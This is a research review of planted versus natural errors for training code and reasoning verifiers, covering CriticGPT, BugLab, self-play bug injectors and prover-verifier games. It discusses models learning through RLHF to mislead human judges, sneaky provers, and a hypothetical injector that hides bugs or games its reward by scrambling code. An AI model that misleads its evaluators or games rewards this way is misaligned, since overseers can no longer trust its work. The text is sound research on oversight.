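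A later reexamination casts doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut each story to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the stories average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question, so the answering model could seldom determine the right answer. The scoring model was never given the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding good.

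Chandna and colleagues repeated the version that used general preferences, with a newer model, full stories for both models, and reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the reward no longer grew at the expense of accuracy. They attribute the original pattern entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs contradicts this. When they kept the newer model and the new format but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the original pattern did not return. That pattern must also have depended on the older model or the answer format.

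The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the repaired model's mistakes. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, Wen's group replies that cutting long texts short is common, and that a scoring model that couldn't see the story was meant to imitate people without enough time to check it.

The programming result has held up better. The code also cut about a third of the programming problems and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. But the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The result remains good evidence that a reward that imitates how people check can teach a model flaws that people miss.

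### Why a flaw can be hard to spot without being natural

The programs also show why how hard a flaw is to catch is a poor guide to how natural it is. In one pair that Wen and colleagues print, the trained model's program passed every test its human judge wrote, but only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program did better on the benchmark, passing 58.3 percent, but people could easily find its mistake because the program was neatly divided into functions.

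The judges missed the flaws largely because of how the programs were written. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so judges gave up following the logic and relied on tests, which the model had in effect learned to make its programs pass. The model also made fewer of the mistakes that programmers habitually look for, such as reading past the end of a list. Those are among the most natural errors in programming, so in this respect the flaws became less natural as they became harder to catch.

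Natural errors are often easy to see, so a collection made up entirely of hard flaws would misrepresent them. Difficulty also doesn't explain why training on planted mistakes transfers so poorly to natural ones. Wu and colleagues found that the poor transfer persisted even on tasks where checking a step was much easier than producing it.

Wen and colleagues also compared deliberate and accidental flaws more directly. Other researchers had built a *probe*, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, and used it on a model trained to write flawed code whenever a trigger appeared. It separated that model's bad programs from its good ones almost perfectly, scoring 99.3 percent where guessing would score 50. On the model trained with the two easiest tests, a similar probe did little better than guessing. This may be because the first model had learned to sabotage on a cue that the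 probe could pick up, and the second had no such cue. If so, the result concerns the models' internal states more than the text of their mistakes. A sneaky prover, which is prompted to add a flaw, is closer to the first model.

To compare the flaws themselves, researchers would need to give the same people natural, planted and learned errors in mixed order, on the same problems and in solutions of similar length. They could use the procedure from *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of reasoning formats. Its participants first mark where the error is, then choose its type from a list that includes wrong calculations, wrong premises and missing steps. All 42 of its flawed solutions contain a single planted error, because natural errors are hard to control, so researchers would need to add natural and learned ones. The marked locations would then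 show whether learned flaws are as hard to find as natural errors, and the chosen types would show whether they are the same kinds of mistake.

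## How planted flaws differ from natural errors

Research on code comes closest to such a comparison, at least for planted flaws and natural errors. It also sets the baseline that learned flaws have to beat.

### Bugs that contractors planted

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family that comments on code written by ChatGPT. For most of the training data, contractors inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's answer and described the bug as if they had caught it in code review. They then checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. The researchers updated the contractors' critic twice while collecting data.

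Bugs planted in this way can be subtle. Like a sneaky prover, the contractors worked against a critic, and they could revise a bug that it caught. But the check was lenient, because a bug passed if the critic missed it at least once in three attempts. If the attempts are independent, a bug that the critic catches half the time passes 88 percent of the time (1 − 0.5³), and one that it catches nine times out of ten passes 27 percent of the time.

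To find out whether tampering left obvious traces, the researchers trained classifiers to tell tampered code from good code. Small classifiers did poorly, and performance improved steadily with size. This rules out the simplest traces, but a large classifier could succeed either by finding the bug or by noticing signs of editing. The critics seem to have relied on something other than what the classifiers detected, because they still caught the planted bug about 54 percent of the time in the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong.

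### How the natural bugs were chosen

McAleese and colleagues compared planted bugs with natural ones from ChatGPT's ordinary training data. For the natural bugs, they used programming answers that a rater had scored low while pointing out a clear problem. The planted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average.

Planted and natural bugs may differ in difficulty largely because of how the researchers built the two sets. The natural set included only bugs that a person had already noticed, while a planted bug was supposed to be included only if a critic had missed it at least once. Suppose a model makes 60 obvious bugs and 40 subtle ones, and raters notice 90 percent of the obvious ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones. The natural set would then have 54 obvious bugs and 8 subtle ones, so the subtle share would fall from 40 percent to 13 percent.

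Selection explains the difference in severity less well. Choosing low-scoring answers should have favored severe natural bugs, but the planted bugs were still more severe.

Two other experiments by the same team suggest how many errors are missing from a set of those already caught. In one, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with its critique, and in 24 percent of cases they found a flaw that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters without critiques marked down only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. Some of the difference may be because CriticGPT flagged only certain answers, or because people believed false alarms, but raters had probably missed many natural errors.

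The other experiment used hard competition problems, where a test suite identifies the wrong programs, so nobody has to notice the bug. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a program that passed and one that failed. An early critic did not significantly help them, so natural bugs can evidently be hard for both people and critics. However, this set leans toward difficult errors because the researchers had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs.

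### Results on planted and natural bugs

Training on planted bugs produced a critic, CriticGPT, that was also useful on natural ones. Contractors preferred its critiques of natural bugs to human ones in 63 percent of comparisons, compared with more than 80 percent for model-written critiques of planted bugs.

Training on planted bugs also skewed which errors the critic reported. The researchers tested a version of CriticGPT trained by reinforcement learning alone, without its usual search over candidate critiques. Relative to ChatGPT, this version did better on planted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. On natural bugs it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, which the researchers attribute to the critic's greater caution and smaller training budget. The critic was more accurate and more thorough on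 natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT trained on a similar budget.

### Why a known bug helps the people who rate critiques

McAleese and colleagues also trained critics without any tampered code, and GPT-4 rated these critics much worse on both planted and natural bugs. At first sight, this suggests that planted flaws are better training material than natural errors, even for catching natural errors.

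The way critics are trained is a more likely explanation. People compare several critiques of the same answer, and their preferences become the reward. Suppose one critique faults the jacket solution for adding the discounts, and another faults it for ignoring sales tax. A rater who already knows the flaw can see which critique found it, but one who doesn't must first work out what is wrong with the solution, and may prefer the critique that sounds more authoritative.

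Saunders and colleagues had faced the same difficulty with summaries. Without a known flaw, they could not tell a valid critique of a poor answer from a misleading critique of a good one. They therefore asked the people who wrote misleading summaries to describe the intended flaw and then check whether other readers had found it.

In the CriticGPT ratings, contractors agreed with one another more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained trivial complaints. They often disagreed about which critique was better when the code was ordinary low-rated code, but agreed more when it had a planted bug and a description of it. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the disagreement over ordinary code made the reward less reliable and so produced worse critics.

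A natural error can also have a description once somebody has found it. The experiment compared planted bugs that raters knew about with unmodified code that had no such description and often no serious bug. This comparison supports training on known, located flaws, whatever their origin. To isolate the effect of planting, researchers would have to train a second critic on natural bugs with equally good descriptions.

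### Detectors trained on bugs made by rules

Detectors trained on bugs made by fixed rules can do much worse on real ones. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) studies neural networks that look for simple mistakes in Python functions, such as using the wrong variable or operator. A rule can plant any number of these bugs, each by swapping a single word or symbol. Earlier detectors trained on such planted bugs had exceeded 90 percent accuracy on test bugs made by the same rules, but on real software, fewer than 10 percent of their warnings were correct.

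He and colleagues traced the failure to two causes by changing the test in stages. On planted bugs, their detector was nearly perfect. When they substituted real bugs from GitHub, its *recall*, the share of bugs it finds, dropped by 56 percent, while its *precision*, the share of its warnings that are correct, dropped by only 7 percent. They then added a large amount of correct code to reflect how rare real bugs are, and precision fell to 3 percent. The detector missed bugs because real ones differ from planted ones, but nearly all its warnings were false mainly because real bugs are rare.

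One test set had 61,539 correct functions and 336 that used a wrong variable. A detector trained only on planted bugs found about 119 of the bugs and wrongly flagged about 3,350 correct functions, so only 3.4 percent of its warnings were right. It flagged only 5 percent of the correct functions, and in a test with equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, about 87 percent of its warnings would have been right.

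The remedy is to train the detector in two stages, starting with about 150,000 functions with planted bugs and the same number without. The second stage uses a few hundred real bugs among tens of thousands of correct functions. For wrong-variable bugs, it had 626 real examples and 118,888 correct functions.

| Training | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
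|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Rare real bugs only | No warnings | 0% | 47.7% | 25.9% |
| Planted bugs, then rare planted bugs | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Planted bugs, then rare real bugs | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

For wrong-variable bugs, the full method gave about 71 warnings, of which 46 were correct. It found fewer bugs than the detector trained only on planted ones, but a programmer could realistically check its warnings. Planted bugs were still necessary, because a detector trained only on real ones never gave a warning.

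The last two rows of the table compare planted and real bugs directly, since only the bugs in the second stage differ. When that stage used real bugs, the detector found 46 wrong variables instead of 21, and its precision nearly doubled. This is good evidence that natural errors can be more useful for training than an equal number of planted ones.

The gap for wrong operators is far larger, with 216 bugs found instead of 29, but it is harder to interpret because many of these "real bugs" were breaches of Python style, such as testing for an empty value with the wrong kind of comparison. When He and colleagues ran the detector on other software and inspected 100 of its operator warnings, 80 concerned code quality and only 6 were bugs. Part of the gap may therefore come from the detector learning programmers' conventions. For wrong variables, 50 of the 100 warnings inspected were bugs. Like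 ChatGPT's natural bugs, the real bugs here are ones that somebody had noticed, and in this case fixed.

### Deliberate and accidental bugs from the same model

Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, used the same model to produce both planted and natural bugs, so differences between the two cannot come from using different models. They told a coding agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 either to plant a subtle bug in a program or to add a feature without breaking anything. In both cases, they kept the result if an existing test failed. The bugs introduced while adding features are natural errors, and no person had to notice them first.

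The planted bugs clustered in a few types, mainly faulty record-keeping and data shared by mistake between two parts of a program. The accidental bugs were more varied, and their mix of types was closer to that of bugs in human-written code. However, the prompt for planting bugs had suggested shared data and corrupted program state, which partly explains the clustering.

The planted bugs were more realistic in size. They involved changes to 1.3 files on average, compared with 4.2 for the accidental bugs and 1.2 for SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems. Which kind looks more like natural bugs in general therefore depends on the measure used.

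Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 54.6 percent of the planted bugs and 41.4 percent of the accidental ones. GPT-5 also repaired a smaller share of the accidental bugs, but the weaker GPT-4o repaired 18.5 percent of the accidental bugs and only 13.4 percent of the planted ones. So planted bugs are not always harder, although the comparison with ChatGPT's already-caught bugs might suggest that they are.

Sonwane and colleagues then used successful repairs of each kind of bug to train a 32-billion-parameter model that already solved 49.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Training on repairs of planted bugs left its score unchanged, while training on the same number of repairs of accidental bugs raised it to 51.9 percent, a gain of about 10 of the 500 problems. A smaller model's score fell slightly after the same training on accidental bugs, from 41.1 to 40.4 percent. These models were learning to repair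 bugs, which is a different skill from judging whether code is correct.

### Planted errors in reasoning and research papers

Outside code, training on planted mistakes can transfer even less well to natural ones. Wu and colleagues tested multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94 percent of planted mistakes but only 8 percent of natural ones. The researchers measured how well the planted mistakes covered the natural ones for multiplication but not for Sudoku, so part of the drop in Sudoku may be because the planted mistakes imitated natural ones less well.

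*Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) compared planted and real errors in research papers. A prompted model put 1,164 contradictions into copies of 257 AI papers, one per copy. An automated reviewer built from Claude models, with no training on these errors, caught more than 70 percent of the contradictions that affected a main claim. On papers withdrawn because of real errors, it identified the stated reason only 16 percent of the time, or 26 percent under a looser standard.

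Some of the planted errors may have been easy to spot as edits. In a sample of 50, human raters judged that 34 percent did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences. But the two tests also differed in subject. The withdrawn papers were mostly in mathematics and physics, and the reviewer was designed for machine learning. Some withdrawal notices were also too vague to match with confidence.

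Selection probably made these natural errors harder to catch, though it had the opposite effect on ChatGPT's bugs. An error that leads to a withdrawal has already got past the authors' own checks, so obvious mistakes should be rare. The way each team found its natural errors could explain much of why they looked easier to catch than planted ones in the OpenAI comparison but harder in this one.

A planted set can also leave out whole kinds of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI reviewers on them. Together, the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A method that only alters existing statements would never produce omissions, and a verifier could score well on the resulting flaws without learning to notice what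 is missing.

Detectors trained on planted errors sometimes work well on natural ones. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to insert unsupported claims into peer reviews, following a detailed list of error types. A detector trained only on these claims found all 20 unsupported claims that experts had marked in real reviews, though with so few cases, its true detection rate could be as low as about 86 percent. Its false-positive rate was 22.1 percent, so if unsupported claims are rare, most of its warnings would be wrong, as they were for the early bug detectors.

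## Learned bug-makers tested on real software bugs

He and colleagues used rules to insert bugs, without checking which ones their detector would miss. Other researchers have trained the bug-maker as well as the detector. Software is a good place to test the result, because public repositories record many accidental bugs that programmers later fixed.

### A learned choice among fixed edits

*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) presents BugLab, a system of two neural networks. A *selector* puts bugs into working Python functions, and a *detector* has to find and repair them. The selector can only choose from a list of small edits, such as using a different variable, swapping two arguments, turning < into >, or changing True to False. An average function in the tests allows about 130 such edits.

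The two networks train in a loop:

1. The selector samples five edits for each function, and a program applies each one to its own copy.
2. The detector trains on the five copies and on the original function, which it should label as free of bugs.
3. The detector's errors show which of the five bugs was hardest for it.
4. The selector trains to choose that edit more often.

People chose the kinds of bug BugLab can introduce, and its selector learned through training which of them to use and where.

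For the main test, Allamanis and colleagues collected 2,374 real bugs from the histories of Python packages. They kept only bugs that one of the selector's available edits could have produced. As a control, they trained the same detector for just as long with a selector that chose edits at random.

| Test | Random selector | Trained selector |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly inserted bugs (a tenth of the functions are clean) | 69.4% | 69.6% |
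| Real bugs located and repaired | 21.2% | 24.2% |
| Fixed versions of the real bugs recognized as clean | 47.5% | 32.9% |

Training the selector barely changed the detector's results on random bugs, but the detector found and repaired about 71 more real bugs. A second type of network improved by a similar amount, from 20.6 to 24.0 percent. This is good evidence that choosing planted bugs for difficulty makes them better for training detectors to handle natural errors.

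The improvement came with more false alarms. After training with the learned selector, the detector flagged 67 percent of the fixed functions, compared with 53 percent for the control. A real bug counted as found only if the detector identified the right place and the right repair, so the improvement did not come simply from flagging more functions. The area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for both missed bugs and false alarms, rose from 0.108 to 0.160 out of a possible 1. Still, when Allamanis and colleagues ran their best detector on popular packages and inspected 1,000 of its warnings, only 19 pointed to real bugs.

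Some of the false alarms may arise because BugLab labels bugs without running the code, so it counts an edit as a bug even if the program behaves as before. For example, Python's "find" function returns −1 when it finds nothing and never returns anything lower, so testing for "equal to −1" and for "at most −1" gives the same result. No detector could tell which version is the "bug", so the edit looks very difficult, and the selector learns to prefer difficult edits. Training a sneaky prover without an answer key has the same problem, since the prover can be rewarded for writing correct solutions.

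The trained selector produced better training material than random selection, even though its mix of bug types was less like that of real bugs. Swapped arguments made up 24 percent of the selector's bugs but only 12 percent of the real ones, while wrong comparisons made up 7 percent instead of 17. Matching the real mix would require changing the type of about 24 percent of the selector's bugs, compared with 19 percent of the random ones.

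### Learning the edits themselves

Even a good selector can only produce bugs as natural as its fixed list of mutation rules allows. *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021) examined whether applying standard mutation rules repeatedly could reproduce real bugs, and concluded that the bugs these rules introduce don't resemble most real ones. The rules could not express the changes needed to make the real bugs, even though those bugs were not especially complex.

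Researchers can learn bug-making edits from real code. In *Learning How to Mutate Source Code from Bug-Fixes*, Tufano, Watson and colleagues (2018) trained networks on past bug fixes to predict the buggy version of working code. The predictions resembled the actual bug in 9 to 45 percent of cases. In *DeepMutants*, Richter and Wehrheim (2021) used a language model to suggest replacements that suit the surrounding code. The resulting bugs represented real ones more accurately than earlier artificial bugs did, and detectors trained on them performed better.

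Both methods train a model by imitation, and neither rewards it for writing bugs that go unnoticed. The results show that a model can learn to make fairly realistic bugs, but they don't show that training against an opponent would make the bugs more realistic.

### Rewarding bugs that a solver sometimes repairs

Newer systems let a language model edit whole repositories. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses one 32-billion-parameter model as both a bug-injector and a solver. The injector works out how to run a project's tests, changes the code so that some of them fail, and then deletes or weakens tests to hide the bug. The solver receives the missing tests and must make them pass.

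The injector's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails a set of automatic checks, for instance because it breaks no tests
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise

With eight attempts, the injector's reward is 0.775 for a bug that the solver repairs once, 0.1 for one repaired four times, and −0.575 for one repaired seven times. The best target is a bug with roughly a 20 percent chance of repair on each attempt. If the chance were 5 percent, all eight attempts would fail about two times in three, and the injector would receive the penalty.

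A sufficiently capable injector could hit this target without teaching the solver anything. For example, Wei and colleagues describe an injector that adds code that fails at random with the ideal probability, then scrambles the whole program so that nobody can find the addition. An injector with less freedom could rely on a single source of difficulty, as someone setting arithmetic problems could keep making the multiplications longer, or it could chain several moderate bugs together. Wei and colleagues derive these strategies from the rules of the game and do not report seeing them. They recommend basing the bugs on varied real code, keeping the injector close to its original instructions, and stopping training before it masters the game.

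When the prompt simply asked for bugs, the injector mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and having it also undo past changes from the project's history worked best. Undoing a past fix can bring back a bug that a programmer once made, so the best injector drew partly on natural errors.

The solver itself is another source of more natural bugs. When one of its repairs fails, the resulting code becomes a new problem, which Wei and colleagues call a *higher-order bug*. The solver was trying to fix the code, so any mistake it adds is a natural error on top of a planted bug. They stop after one such step because further steps would be more likely to repeat existing bugs. They don't measure the contribution of higher-order bugs separately.

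The method raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also did better than training the same model on problems that people had written or checked. However, the results were almost as good when Wei and colleagues removed the solve rate from the reward and rewarded the injector for any valid bug, so the gains are little evidence that it learned to make bugs difficult. They suspect that the solve rate, a single noisy number, gives the injector too little information about what makes a bug difficult. The injector still changed during training, because it shared its weights with the improving solver.

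### Hard to repair and hard to notice

Training an injector does not necessarily make its bugs harder. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rewards an injector for bugs that are useful for teaching. A bug qualifies if the student model always fails to repair it but a fixed teacher model succeeds at least half the time, or if the student sometimes succeeds and the teacher succeeds more often.

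Liang and colleagues compared this injector with a frozen version that had received no such reward. The student repaired 24.0 percent of the trained injector's bugs on all four attempts, compared with 8.7 percent of the frozen injector's. For the teacher, the figures were 60.0 and 39.1 percent. The trained injector's bugs were easier to repair, as expected with a reward that requires the teacher to succeed. The size of the differences is uncertain because the percentages could come from as few as 25 bugs for the trained injector and 23 for the frozen one. Liang and colleagues did not measure whether either set resembled real bugs.

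Neither system rewards bugs for being hard to notice, since the solver already knows that something is broken. A deleted module is easy to notice but takes a lot of work to repair, whereas a reversed comparison may go unnoticed for years but take seconds to fix once someone points it out. Developers can also make repair harder by planting more bugs, without making any single bug subtler. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to plant between 1 and 60 bugs in each machine-learning project. The best model's success rate fell from 95 percent on the easiest level to 9 percent on the hardest.

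BugLab separately measured how well its detector found bugs and how well it repaired them. On real bugs, the detector picked the right location 31 percent of the time, but it chose the right repair 71 percent of the time when given the location. Finding bugs, which is what a verifier has to do, was harder than repairing them.

A more recent study, *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), tests only whether reviewers notice a bug. Twelve language models judged hardware designs written in Verilog without running them. Forty-two of the designs had two flawed versions, one with a single planted edit and one that a code-writing model had got wrong by accident. The reviewers missed the accidental error in 28 of 504 cases and the planted one in 9 of 504. Mahmud suggests that planted errors are easier to notice because they change one visible symbol, while accidental errors sit in code that a model wrote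 to look right.

In the CriticGPT experiments, by contrast, the planted bugs were harder to catch than the natural ones, but a person had already noticed those natural bugs. Mahmud's natural bugs came from designs that failed an automatic test. Mahmud did not include learned flaws, so the result sets a target for them but does not show whether they would reach it.

### Steering a bug-maker toward real bugs

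*Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* comes closest to testing whether training a bug-maker helps with natural errors. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is both the bug generator and the fixer. The generator may edit a correct program in any way, as long as the result runs and fails a test. The generator earns the full reward if the fixer repairs the bug in one, two or three of four attempts.

The test uses 127 programming tasks, each with bugs from four sources. For the set the paper calls "human", annotators deliberately planted bugs in correct programs. Two other sets contain natural errors that language models made while trying to solve the tasks. For the fourth set, people edited a model's failed solutions.

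| Training | Planted by annotators | Edited model errors | Errors by Qwen-7B | Errors by gpt-oss-20b | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 30.8% | 7.1% | 7.0% | 25.8% |
| Frozen generator | 58.3% | 30.7% | 10.2% | 12.6% | 27.9% |
| Trained generator | 63.7% | 31.5% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
| Trained and anchored generator | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

Training the generator helped the fixer with planted bugs but not with natural errors. The comparison is slightly unfair because the fixer with the frozen generator also practiced on some reference bugs from the four sources. With the same practice, the fixer with the trained generator averaged 29.5 percent, which was 1.6 points higher, or about 8 of 508 repairs.

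The paper's summary describes the opposite pattern, in which self-play helps with bugs written by models and hurts with human ones. Another set of its results seems to fit this summary, with the same method repairing 31.7 percent of the annotators' bugs and 12.6 and 15.0 percent of the two models' errors. The paper doesn't explain the conflict. The second set may come from later in training, since performance rose at first and then fell. In both sets of results, training the generator changed the number of repaired natural errors by at most three out of 127 for each model.

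*Anchoring* made a much larger difference. It uses 900 reference bugs from the same four sources, but from other tasks. The fixer trains on some of them, and the generator gets extra reward when its edits resemble them. A separate model measures the resemblance by turning each edit into a list of numbers and comparing it with the five nearest reference edits. The average was 29.5 percent with only the fixer's training on reference bugs, 30.9 percent with only the extra reward, and 36.1 percent with both. Using both also raised the repair rate on both models' errors to 21.3 percent.

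This is the best evidence that a learned bug-maker needs examples of natural errors, because rewarding it for difficulty was not enough. However, the reference bugs came from the same sources as the test, so the gains may not extend to errors by other models. The generator's edits also grew more similar to the reference bugs during training, but it was rewarded for that similarity, so the change is not independent evidence that the edits became natural.

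The paper also tried a generator limited to fixed edits, much like BugLab's selector. The fixer then repaired only 3.9 and 3.1 percent of the two models' errors, less than before any training. BugLab's selector probably did better on real bugs because BugLab's test contained only bugs that a single edit could produce. A model's failed solution may be wrong in several places and may never have been close to working. Even Anthropic's Sonnet, given the test results, repaired only 44.9 percent of each model's errors, compared with 81.1 percent of the annotators' bugs.

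### Bugs made by accident

Another approach is to use the bugs a coding agent makes by accident, rather than asking it to write them. In the BugPilot experiments by Sonwane and colleagues, described earlier, accidental bugs were more varied than deliberate ones and harder for the agent's own model to repair. They were also better for training the larger of two other models.

The paper's summary reports a 2 percent training benefit with half the training data, but its direct comparison used about 1,200 successful repairs from each source. The lead over the better of two existing bug collections was only about six problems out of 500.

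Training on deliberate bugs also made the model less reliable. The share of problems it solved in all three runs fell from 37.0 to 33.0 percent, while training on accidental bugs raised it to 39.4 percent. The share it solved in at least one run rose slightly in both cases.

These results suggest that a flaw may turn out differently when a model plants it on purpose. That would matter for sneaky provers, because Kirchner and colleagues begin by prompting for a flaw. But BugPilot does not isolate the effect of intention, because the accidental bugs also came with far larger code changes, averaging about 207 lines instead of 15. A fairer test would compare accidental bugs with deliberate ones planted in new features of the same size.

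Some of the accidental "bugs" may not be mistakes. In one published example, adding a component broke a test that expected a fixed list of components. In another, the failing test printed a message congratulating the programmer on improving the contrast of a color scheme. The easiest way to fix such a "bug" may be to undo useful work.

Sonwane and colleagues point out that accidental bugs will also become scarcer as models improve. Learned flaws would be most valuable at that stage, but fewer natural errors would be available to guide them.

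### What carries over to reasoning

The main advantage of software is that tests can confirm that a free-form edit broke something. An answer key for a mathematics problem covers only the final answer, so developers can't simply copy these bug-makers for single reasoning steps unless the reasoning is formal enough for a proof checker.

The problem of mislabeled work carries over, and even tests don't remove it. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly faulty designs worked correctly and had failed only because of how the simulator ran them. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers had seemed to miss. Rewarding a bug-maker for going unnoticed would push it toward such cases, because reviewers are very unlikely to flag correct work as flawed. Labels for reasoning steps are less reliable than software tests, so the risk there is probably greater.

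Anchoring should be easier to transfer. A solver's failed attempts at problems with known answers provide plenty of natural errors to use as references. The hard part is measuring resemblance, because two solutions can use nearly the same words and contain different mistakes. For instance, "take 35 percent off" is wrong for the jacket with two successive discounts but right for a jacket with a single 35 percent discount.

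The false-alarm rates do not apply directly to model-written solutions. Bugs are rare in published code, while models often fail at hard problems, so a larger share of warnings from an equally accurate verifier would be correct.

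## Where training collapses

Several of the papers describing these systems also report failed runs, in which the prover stopped producing useful flaws or the verifier stopped improving. The failures have different causes, so a fix for one may not help with another. Most of the experiments compare only a few runs, and some change several things at once, so most of the proposed causes are unproven.

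### A verifier of the wrong size

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size while keeping the prover the same. Training went much the same way when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. When it had one ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read.

One of these solutions answers the earlier problem about Shawna's father, who is 45. It opens with several sentences about introducing "useful notations" to explain "useful concepts". It then gives 3 × 5 as 190 dollars, adds 300 and 190 to get 385, and concludes that somebody paid 385 dollars. A verifier trained on such text learns to reject nonsense, which doesn't help it catch subtle errors.

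When the verifier was as large as the prover, the provers became accurate but again hard to read, and the verifier did not become harder to fool over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check solutions at all, while a verifier that closely resembles the prover makes mistakes the prover can predict. They could not rule out poor tuning as the cause, since they had tuned the mix of old and new solutions only for a verifier one thousandth the size of the prover.

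The runs that rewarded the prover only for being convincing make poor tuning a less likely explanation. Verifiers with 0.3% to 1% of the prover's compute gained the most from that training, while smaller verifiers and those equal in size to the prover gained less. The researchers had again tuned the mix at 0.1%, but that size wasn't among the best, so tuning alone doesn't explain why medium-sized verifiers did well.

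Training does not always fail when the prover and verifier are the same size. The verifiers in Self-Play Critic and in the system of Juneja and colleagues improved against provers of their own size. However, these verifiers judge single steps instead of whole solutions, which may explain the different outcome.

Juneja and colleagues also tried a 13-billion-parameter model as the prover, the verifier, or both. Accuracy was highest when it filled both roles, about 3.8 points above the original pair, and enlarging the prover helped more than enlarging the verifier. But the larger model was Llama-2, a generation older than the Llama-3.1 it replaced, so the test can't separate the effect of size from that of model generation.

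*TraceForge* reports a failure that seems to contradict the OpenAI results. Its critic was initially smaller than its generator, and within a few hundred steps it learned shortcuts that worked well on new pairs of examples but gave the generator nothing to learn from. Using a critic at least as large as the generator fixed the problem.

The two critics had different tasks, though. The one in *TraceForge* had to distinguish real reasoning from generated reasoning, so quirks of style were valid evidence, and a small model could succeed by detecting them alone. A math verifier has to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, and on grade-school problems a much smaller model can often check a calculation that it would struggle to plan. The best size ratio therefore probably depends on the task, and developers cannot carry it over from one system to another.

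### Role separation

Style can also mislead a verifier of mathematics. After the first round, most of the correct solutions in its training pool come from the helpful prover and most of the wrong ones from the sneaky prover. If the two write differently, the verifier can label solutions by style. For example, if helpful solutions to the jacket problem began with "We find" and sneaky ones with "Let us", the verifier could do well in training without checking any discounts. The next sneaky prover could then fool it just by changing its opening words.

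To measure this, Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small classifier to guess which prover had written a solution, using a new classifier for every 400 steps of prover training. The classifier has to be small because a capable one could tell the provers apart by finding the mistakes. Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

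Under signed relative convincingness, the reward that puts convincingness first, the classifier's score came close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last. Under correctness-gated convincingness, which puts being right or wrong first, the provers were easy to tell apart in every round. This was also the reward under which the verifier became easier to fool between rounds 1 and 3.

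The researchers' explanation is that once the provers have separated, their solutions no longer make the verifier more robust. The pattern fits this explanation, but the two rewards also differ in other ways, and no experiment changed only the separation. A direct test would have a third model rewrite every solution in the same style, keeping the mistakes, before the verifier sees it.

A classifier score near 0.5 is little evidence of useful flaws unless the sneaky prover's answers are also wrong. A sneaky prover that ignored its instructions and solved every problem correctly would be just as hard to tell from the helpful one.

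### One-sided games

A game can also fail because one player wins nearly all the time. After the first round of Self-Play Critic, the trained prover fooled the newly trained critic only 13.2 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues still used this pairing to produce the next round of training data, which they mixed with the first round's. The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, the test of natural errors, fell from 76.8 to 72.0 percent.

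Chen and colleagues then paired the same prover with the original critic, and the prover fooled it 32.5 percent of the time. Training on those games, again mixed with first-round data, gave 77.7 percent. They suspect that the critic in the failed run had overfitted, and compare the situation to chess, where players learn most from opponents of similar strength.

A more specific reason may be that the lopsided game supplied fewer useful training examples. The critic wrote four critiques of each flawed step, and the most useful steps were those where some critiques were right and others wrong. In the first round, training on these contrasting pairs had given 76.8 percent, compared with 75.0 percent without them. If every flaw were equally hard, a 13.2 percent failure rate would produce a mixed set of four critiques for 43 percent of flaws, and a 32.5 percent rate would do so for 78 percent.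 The real shares are probably lower because some flaws are easier than others, but the lopsided game would still produce fewer mixed sets.

The main reason to train a prover was to find mistakes that the current critic misses. Under the repair, the prover no longer searches for these, because an older critic misses different mistakes. The repair also did more to prevent a loss than to produce a gain over the first round.

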